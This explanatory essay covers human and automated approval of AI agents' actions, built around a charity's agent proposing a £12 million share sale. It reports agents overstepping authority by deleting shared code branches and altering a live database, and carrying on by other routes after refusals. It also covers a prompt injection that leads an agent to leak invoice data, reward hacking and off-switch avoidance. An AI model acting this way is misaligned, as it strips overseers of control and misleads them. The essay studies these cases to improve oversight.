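Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of Claude Code and of agents that customers built on the company's models. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

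These figures include the times the agent stopped, but not the times it should have stopped and didn't. An agent could produce the 11% figure whether it asked before every risky action or only a tenth of them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers. Claude also classified the sessions itself, and the researchers couldn't check them by hand because of privacy rules.

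Users approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience. Newcomers let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it 750 times do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps in advance to watching and intervening. That can work well for code, which a programmer can usually restore. It would do little to protect the founder's stake, because signing a contract is too quick to interrupt.

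People seem to be less involved in the actions of customers' agents when tasks are more complex. A person had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of the 998,481 actions sampled, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

Agents sometimes exceed their authority. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server. In another, it tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the agent took initiative the user had not intended. An overeager agent may act without asking for approval, so even a careful approver would have no chance to refuse. This is another reason to have the charity's bank hold back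 unapproved transfers.

What an agent does after a refusal also matters. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had refused several of an agent's requests while fixing a program. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. Agents normally look for an alternative after a refusal, which is often what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. If the board turned down £12 million for the founder's stake, for example, it might be happy for the agent to look for a better price, but not for it to offer the same buyer half the shares.

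### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many. Anthropic's account of auto mode reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. To avoid prompts, about 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off.

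People who approve 97% of an agent's requests may still be reading them. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. The low refusal rate under the Voting Rights Act was hard to interpret for a similar reason. To find out whether people are reading the requests, somebody has to slip in one that they should refuse.

Anthropic had a research vendor study how 1,053 paid testers responded to permission prompts. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

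Fatigue may well explain the fall from 17% to 5%, although the people who reached 50 prompts could also have been the quickest to approve from the start. It can't explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command while they were still fresh. They were busy with another task, had little reason to expect a trap, and had less to lose than a programmer at work because the code wasn't theirs. Even so, halving the number of prompts would give a company no good reason to expect its users to catch most dangerous commands.

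People describe their own reviewing more favorably. After the interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee called reading and approving each request "exhausting", and another admitted to reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away.

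The survey does suggest that people focus their attention sensibly. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and nobody checked their answers against what they clicked. If their answers are accurate, the worst mistakes should come from dangerous requests that look routine.

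*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do (six reports involved both). For instance, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Of the cases of harm with a clear outcome, 40% were beyond recovery.

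These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people don't publicly complain about prompts that worked. Better review would not have prevented all 105 cases. Most of the reports had other causes, such as the model choosing a wrong action (130) or weak protections in the software that runs the agent (147).

Zhong and colleagues propose replacing most approval prompts with a file system that keeps an agent's changes provisional until the user accepts them in one batch. They built one and gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The method works only for actions that can be kept provisional. Nobody can take back a password that an agent has already read, so the system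 still requires the user's approval before an agent opens sensitive files. For the charity's sale, the closest equivalent to a provisional change is an unsigned contract.

### Can users set the rules in advance?

If people are bad at judging requests one at a time, they might do better by deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on everyday tasks with people who do not work in software. Yan preregistered the experiment, publicly filing the planned outcomes and analyses before collecting the main data.

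Yan recruited 121 adults in the United States through a testing website in August 2026 and paid them $10 each; 113 were usable participants. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one imaginary day of email, an airport trip and follow-up work. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven were overreach, going beyond those tasks. The overreaching actions included reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

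The participants used one of three permission systems:

- Under case-by-case approval, they allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- Under automated review, a model had already allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant.
- Under user-written rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

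| | Case by case | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| All overreach that went ahead | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 148 of 245 (60.4%) |

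User-written rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for several comparisons. Participants completed most of the necessary actions under all three systems. Yan had predicted that the rules would save time and better match people's earlier preferences, but the data supported neither prediction. The rules saved an estimated 12.9 seconds compared with case-by-case approval, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost.

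The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Every request to read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate there, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. They didn't know what requests were coming, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the overreach. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead did so automatically.

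Some of the approvals were not mistakes. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and a user who knowingly accepts an unrequested favour has authorised it. Excluding that call, people still approved 32% of overreaching actions when they decided case by case, and 61% of those they were asked about under their own "ask" rules.

Yan cautions that the experiment compares whole systems, which differed in when people decided, how broadly, and who wrote the rules, so it can't show that user-written rules themselves caused the worse results. It also can't identify why participants with their own rules approved more often, because they saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". That choice doesn't explain the whole gap, though, since 60.4% of all overreach, including what "never" blocked, went ahead under user-written rules.

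Participants also weren't all assigned at random, because Yan later added people to the rules group to bring its size closer to the others. The original random assignment produced 94 usable participants, only 16 of whom wrote rules. In that sample, the gap between rules and case-by-case approval was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), so the later recruits did not create the result. Still, it comes from one imaginary day that lasted about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at risk.

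Fewer prompts did not make people more careful here either. People with automated review saw ten requests, seven of which were overreach, and approved at least as large a share as people who saw all 18. Participants felt in control under all three systems, so a company can't judge its approval prompts by whether users feel in control.

### What should a prompt show?

A request can look harmless when the reason to refuse it comes from something that happened several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the user would see no reason to refuse in a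 normal approval prompt.

In an experiment published in November 2026, Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four displays, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half legitimate and half breaking the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The first display gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. The volunteer still had to judge whether that was allowed.

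| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 s |
| With combined effect stated | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 s |

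Most of the improvement came with the extra evidence, which cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. The summary of consequences may have cut them further, by an adjusted 7.9 points, but the study was too small to be sure. The 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Decisions took about five seconds less with the summary than with the log. For violations that depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either display.

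The better displays also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, which is a bigger problem when bad requests are rare. If only 20 of 1,000 requests were bad and people behaved as they did in the experiment, replacing the short description with the fullest display would stop about 6 more bad requests and block about 57 more good ones. That would be acceptable if an email could resolve each mistaken refusal, but not if each one lost a sale. People probably wouldn't behave the same way, however, because Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare. They also point out that a summary gives people something new to trust, and the experiment didn't test whether people would notice a wrong one. Their analysis was not preregistered.

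### How automated approval decides

Unlike users, software doesn't get tired of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a setting that lets a model, rather than the user, decide whether to permit an action. The setting became available to all users in July, and in August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

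Anthropic describes how the system handles each proposed action:

1. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and those that match a narrow rule the user has set. It suspends very broad rules that would let almost any command through.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can review and reverse them.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

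The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead the classifier to a bad decision. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For instance, a request to "clean up old branches" does not permit the agent to delete the copies on a shared server. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

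Anthropic published these error rates for the version it described:

| Test material | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions let through (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks let through (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but lets through more of the actions the system is meant to stop. The 17% is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only 52 cases, and a standard calculation puts the true rate between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to, for example by treating approval of one action as approval of a similar one. In the charity example, a checker would be making the same mistake if it treated "we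 should diversify" in the board's minutes as permission to sell the founder's stake.

In the test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it would have allowed. A system requiring both approvals would therefore still have let through 110 dangerous commands, compared with 116 for auto mode alone, so a second check by someone who isn't paying attention adds very little protection.

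Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own setting, possibly based on the work they were doing. Separately, the company Apollo Research wrote artificial attacks, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on a set that Anthropic had not seen.

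Anthropic sells the product and produced or commissioned most of this evidence. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode beats constant prompts, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. In an outside test reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios, partly because edits inside the project folder never reach the classifier. The testers wrote those scenarios to be hard to judge, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it is relevant to high-discretion actions, which are difficult because the agent's authority is ambiguous.

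Other automated checks leave less to interpretation. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to create others and compares this history with the user's instructions. When the monitor could block actions, one model did something unsafe in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and another in 7, down from 58. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The models were small and the tasks artificial. The monitor also needs a complete record of what the agent did. When the researchers removed part of that record, the monitor detected fewer violations, and blocking every doubtful case stopped many more legitimate tasks.

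### From coding prompts to a £12 million sale

The figures on fatigue apply least to high-discretion actions, because the board will see one proposal to sell the founder's stake, not fifty in a morning. Claude Code's users already treat larger decisions differently, rejecting 3% of its permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The 39% suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they spot dangerous ones, since they often reject a plan because they want a different one.

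Even when decisions are rare, approvers may miss a bad request because they don't expect one. People refused about 60% of overreach in Yan's case-by-case group, where 7 of 18 requests were overreach, and 45% of unsafe requests with the plainest display in the November experiment, where half were unsafe. When a single dangerous command appeared during other work, they refused it 13.6% of the time. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to expectations. A board that has approved five sound proposals in a row should still assume that it will read the sixth less critically.

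The finding that people decide better with more evidence should apply well here. Even an alert trustee can't object to an unanswered £13 million bid if it isn't in the papers. The approval page should show the board's original instructions, the exact terms, and a short statement of what the sale would do, such as cutting the income for grants by a third. It should also list every bidder and the date of the last reply, taken from the message log.

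Auto mode's error rates do not show how well a classifier could judge the price of a private company, because auto mode's classifier judges only whether a command is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. A similar classifier could usefully check whether the board has approved this buyer at this price. It should err towards blocking, as auto mode's first stage does, because a false alarm on one sale takes only a few minutes of the treasurer's time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

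None of these experiments measured a board deciding about a large sum with its own reputation at stake, so the charity can't get its chance of catching a bad sale from them. It could estimate that chance with the vendor's method, by having an outside adviser occasionally submit a seriously flawed proposal and withdraw it before anyone signs. The trustees would have to agree to such tests beforehand. Ten tests would give only a rough estimate. If the board caught five of the flawed proposals, its true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. That range extends just below 25%, the rate under which approval cost more than it saved in the earlier calculation.

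## How can an approver judge an action whose reasons it cannot follow?

Suppose the charity's AI agent recommends selling the founder's stake for £12 million, and the board asks why. The agent might give no reason, because the company that operates it treats its methods as a trade secret. It might produce a 400-page valuation that no trustee can check. Or it might give a short, sensible reason, such as spreading the charity's risk, when the recommendation really came from a habit, learned in training, of closing deals.

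These situations need different remedies. If the agent withholds its reasons, the board can demand them. If the reasons are too complex, the board needs help to assess them. But if the stated reasons are not the real ones, a longer explanation may only mislead the board further. Trust law has dealt mostly with withheld reasons, and its rules on them are surprisingly favorable to trustees.

### Trustees' right to withhold reasons

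In *Re Beloved Wilkes' Charity* (1851), the trustees of a charity had chosen one boy over another and would not tell the disappointed boy's father why. Lord Truro, the Lord Chancellor, refused to make them. He held that the court would examine whether they had deliberated honestly and fairly, but generally not whether they had decided correctly. He thought it often prudent for trustees to state only that they had "met and considered and come to a conclusion". If they did give a reason and it didn't justify the decision, the court could correct them, so explaining a decision carried a risk that trustees could avoid by staying silent.

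The Court of Appeal extended this protection to written records in 1964. Trustees could divide the Marquess of Londonderry's family fund among 22 descendants. One of them, Lady Helen Walsh, thought her share was too small and demanded the trustees' minutes and letters. Harman (1964), in *Londonderry, Re*, held that she could not see the minutes because they would reveal the reasons that trustees may keep to themselves. Otherwise, he thought, trustees would have to write nothing down or destroy their papers after every meeting. Lord Justice Salmon added that explaining decisions would embitter families and that few people would agree to be trustees if they had to do so.

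The protection covers reasons more than facts. Harman said that beneficiaries could read both a solicitor's note summarising the state of the fund and legal advice about the trustees' powers and duties. He also said that very different considerations would apply if a beneficiary sued to challenge the validity of the trustees' actions.

Briggs (2008), in *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor*, decided that the rule was still good law. Three children wanted to read their late father's letter telling the trustees of a family trust how he hoped they would use the money. The trustees refused because they feared a family quarrel. Briggs thought secrecy helps trustees make discreet inquiries, for instance about whether a beneficiary has a life-threatening illness. He accepted that unworthy trustees might also use it to hide their failings.

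However, trustees who ask a court to approve their decision largely give up this protection. Briggs explained that they will in practice have to disclose their reasons, whereas trustees defending a challenge may decline. The trustees in his case intended to ask the court to approve a final distribution of the fund. He read the father's letter in private, found their refusal to disclose it reasonable, and would have let them keep it secret if they had not planned to apply. He proposed to order disclosure because the letter would have to come out when they applied.

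An AI agent that asks for approval is in the applicant's position, so it should have to explain itself too. Most of the arguments for secrecy don't apply to it. Software doesn't need to be persuaded to serve unpaid, and it can't destroy its records if a separate system keeps the logs. A better reason for secrecy is to protect other people's confidential information. For example, the second bidder may have told the agent about its finances on condition that the buyer never learned of them. In that case, the board can do what Briggs did and read the material privately.

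Jersey's judges doubt that the right to withhold reasons should cover a trustee's core obligations, such as giving beneficiaries information. *From Bishops To Blessings* concludes that they are leaning towards rejecting *Breakspear* there. The distinction is useful for software. Choosing which buyer to recommend is a matter of judgement, but the list of people who made offers is part of the agent's account of what it did, so the board should always get it.

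### Checks that need no expertise

Courts often approve trustees' decisions on subjects the trustee knows better than the judge. They do this partly by checking things a person can understand without knowing the subject. Each check relies on an assumption about the decision-maker, and some of those assumptions are doubtful for software.

A judge can look for a conflict of interest. The Jersey court in the *H Trust* case could see that selling was the obvious way for the trustee to collect its fees, even without knowing London property prices. This works when the interests are on record. The operator's commission on the founder's stake would be in a contract, but a habit that a model learned in training would not. If the board found no conflict, it would be reassured about the company but learn little about the model.

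Judges can also examine procedure. After the Guernsey court criticised trustees for their undocumented "rolling decision", another Guernsey court in 2016 praised trustees whose papers showed decisions "properly recorded and reasoned". Such records are useful evidence because a careless trustee would need some effort to produce them. But an AI agent can write flawless minutes of a deliberation that had no effect on its choice, so the board should check for events outside the agent's control, such as a valuer's visit to the company's warehouse.

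Independent advice is another check. The Longleat trustees told Matthews that a senior barrister had confirmed they had the power they wanted to use, but they kept the advice itself confidential. A judge can give some weight to trustees having taken advice, and more if he can see what the adviser knew. The adviser needs her own source of facts and must also understand the question. The charity can easily find someone to value a private company, but it may not find anyone who understands a trading strategy that no human has ever used.

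Finally, a court can appoint an opponent, like the solicitor in the Longleat case. She doesn't have to know more than the trustees, but she needs access to the evidence and a reason to look for flaws. The judge must also be able to recognise a flaw once she points it out. Several proposals for supervising AI also depend on the assumption that it is easier to see a mistake when somebody shows it to you than to find it yourself.

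### When does a fallible approver help?

An approver who can't follow the reasons will make mistakes. Whether she is still worth asking depends on how many she makes, and on what the agent would do without her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this with a simple model. A robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has three choices:

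- act at once, which gives the person a value of $U$, positive or negative;
- switch itself off, which gives her 0; or
- announce the plan and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off.

If she always decides correctly, waiting gives her $U$ when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad. The robot can't do better by acting alone. Its gain from waiting, compared with its next best choice, is

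$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\}.$$

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting alone yields $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average. Asking a perfect approver yields 6, because she stops every bad action, so $\Delta$ is 4. Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Asking then yields

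$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e.$$

This is better than acting alone only if $e$ is below 0.4. An approver who is right 70% of the time raises the average from 2 to 3. One who decides by coin toss lowers it to 1, and one who approves everything leaves it at 2.

More generally, if the action is good with probability $p$, gains $G$ when good and loses $L$ when bad, asking is better than acting alone if

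$$e < \frac{(1-p)L}{pG + (1-p)L}.$$

When $G$ and $L$ are equal, this becomes $e < 1-p$. An agent that is 95% sure of its plan gains from asking only if the approver errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because she has little idea when to stop the car and it has little uncertainty about where to go.

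That reasoning is dangerous if the agent does the calculation. Suppose it believes that an action has a 60% chance of being good when the true chance is 30%. The agent would think that asking an approver with a 40% error rate made no difference. In fact, acting alone loses 4 on average, and asking her cuts the loss to 1. The charity should therefore not let the agent decide that the board is too unreliable to be worth asking.

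Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model human error in a way that flatters approvers. Their person mostly errs when little is at stake. If $\beta$ measures how unreliable she is, she allows an action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where $e$ is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not the error rate. As the stakes grow, her mistakes almost disappear. That may describe carelessness fairly well. It doesn't describe a trustee who can't understand a valuation, because she won't understand it any better when it concerns £12 million.

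Later papers examined how uncertain an agent needs to be. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an agent that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational person stop it, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it becomes useless. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), when the person's rationality is limited, the agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

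*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent that knows things the approver does not will sometimes avoid being switched off, even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. In the simplest case, the agent shares the board's goals and has read every message from the buyers, while the board has read none, so the agent can choose better alone. Letting the two communicate may not help, since Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make the agent defer less.

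These models all assume that the agent is trying to help. An agent with other aims may avoid asking the board even when asking would be best for the charity, which is a good reason to have the bank enforce the approval rule. The models also treat the approver's error rate as fixed, while the technical proposals that follow are meant to lower it.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and attack each other's case. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner, and developers can use the verdicts to train the debaters. Irving and colleagues hoped that a true claim would be easier to defend than a false one when a capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

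In 2022 experiments, short debates about reading passages did not help judges. Debate worked better in experiments from 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, because they could quote the relevant parts. It helped less or not at all when the judge could see everything. In the charity's case, debate would probably be more useful for revealing the second bidder's message than for settling a disagreement over how to value the company.

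*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested people on obscure scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and collected 507 judgments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

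Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Carro and colleagues compared this with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Accuracy showed no real change among people who had a consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Most approval of AI agents resembles consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In earlier experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

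Even after the debate, people were wrong 42.4% of the time. In the example with +10 and −10, an approver with that error rate would yield 1.76, slightly less than acting without her. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting raised accuracy to 65.3%, which would yield 2.53. These error rates come from questions chosen to be difficult, so they wouldn't carry over to the sale of the founder's stake. But they do show that an approver's judgement can improve and still be too inaccurate to make asking her better than acting without her.

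Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions that the debate did not cover. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value is 1.0, so this is not good statistical evidence for the claim. Results for weaker AI judges varied. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

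Debaters can also win by how they present their case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and choose the culprit. In most of the debates, one side put a misleading point first, argued fallaciously, used jargon or wrote more. These rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

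The experiment probably makes debate look weaker than it is. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the manipulation. But people in the experiment could earn a bonus for the right answer and had nothing else to do, whereas an approver may be short of time.

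In a simpler version of debate, one system proposes an answer, and another, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it and explains why. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic problems, with weaker AI models as judges. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by reducing the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in those three. One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

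The pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failures, judges mostly summarised the critic's objection as one more opinion. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but both conditions make sense for a human board. If the critic's objection is that the agent ignored a higher bid, a trustee should phone the bidder instead of deciding which system sounds more convincing.

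*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the same idea. The AI advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to a few simple points that the judge can verify, rather than trying to win. This improved weak judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average compared with debate. For the charity, one system might value the stake at £12 million and another at £15 million, and they might find that the whole difference comes from the forgotten £3 million warehouse. The trustees could then look up who owns the warehouse without needing to understand discounted cash flows.

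### Training with an opponent

Debate can shape an agent during training, before it asks for approval. When developers train a model to satisfy an AI judge, the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent that learned to do this would be good at getting approval, whether or not its actions deserved it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent this. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model on mathematics problems with known answers, but used the answers only to measure the results. Each round went as follows:

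1. The model, in the role of "Alice", solved a problem.
2. The same model, as "Bob", wrote a critique of the solution.
3. A weaker model, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct.
4. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her answers got worse, because she was learning to convince the judge of wrong solutions. With Bob, the judge stayed about as reliable as before for much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers directly, so debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a fallible judge. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

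Bob could cheat too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer, and he won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, which fixed the problem but kept Bob from explaining complicated errors properly. They think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. A charity that adds a critic to its approval process should watch for this too, since a critic credited for every refusal will object to every sale.

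Whatever the word count, a dishonest system in a debate may also build an argument with so many steps that its opponent can detect that it is flawed but cannot locate the flaw. Theorists have proposed protocols that reduce this problem under certain assumptions. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight methods in which debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

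### Explanations that a weaker checker can follow

Another approach is to train the agent to explain itself so that a less capable checker can verify the explanation. Researchers at OpenAI, led by Jan Hendrik Kirchner, tried this with school mathematics in 2024, using a "prover-verifier game". They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover for convincing it with incorrect ones. Then they retrained the verifier on the sneaky prover's best attempts and repeated the process.

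People with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions as the training went on. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the answer right, but it explained its solutions more clearly. Elasky and colleagues add that the method aims at clear reasoning and doesn't directly reward true conclusions.

The approach suits subjects where every step can be checked. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, even if no person understands why it works. Parts of a valuation can be checked in a similar way. The agent could link every figure to the page of the company's accounts it came from, and a simple program could check the sums. But the trustees would still have to decide whether a 10% discount for an uncertain market is sensible. Checking what the agent wrote also cannot reveal what it left out, so an explanation could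 be correct in every line and still omit the unanswered bidder.

### Rewarding plans that the approver can foresee

Some plans are hard to follow because each step looks harmless and the purpose becomes clear only at the end. An agent trained on final results can learn such plans without anyone intending it. For example, if developers reward an agent for every completed sale, the agent might learn to stop answering rival bidders early on, because a seller with only one offer is more likely to accept.

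Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning passes credit for the final result back to the earlier steps that led to it. MONA does not. An overseer looks at each step when the agent takes it and estimates how useful it will be later. If $r_t$ is the immediate reward for step $t$ and $A_t$ is the overseer's estimate, the agent learns to choose the step with the highest

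$$r_t + A_t.$$

Nothing that happens afterwards changes that score. The agent can still learn to make long plans, but only when the overseer can see the point of each step. In the sales example, ignoring a bidder would score badly no matter how many sales it later produced, because an overseer would see no good reason for it.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, it kept writing useful tests because the overseer judged them before anyone knew whether the program would pass.

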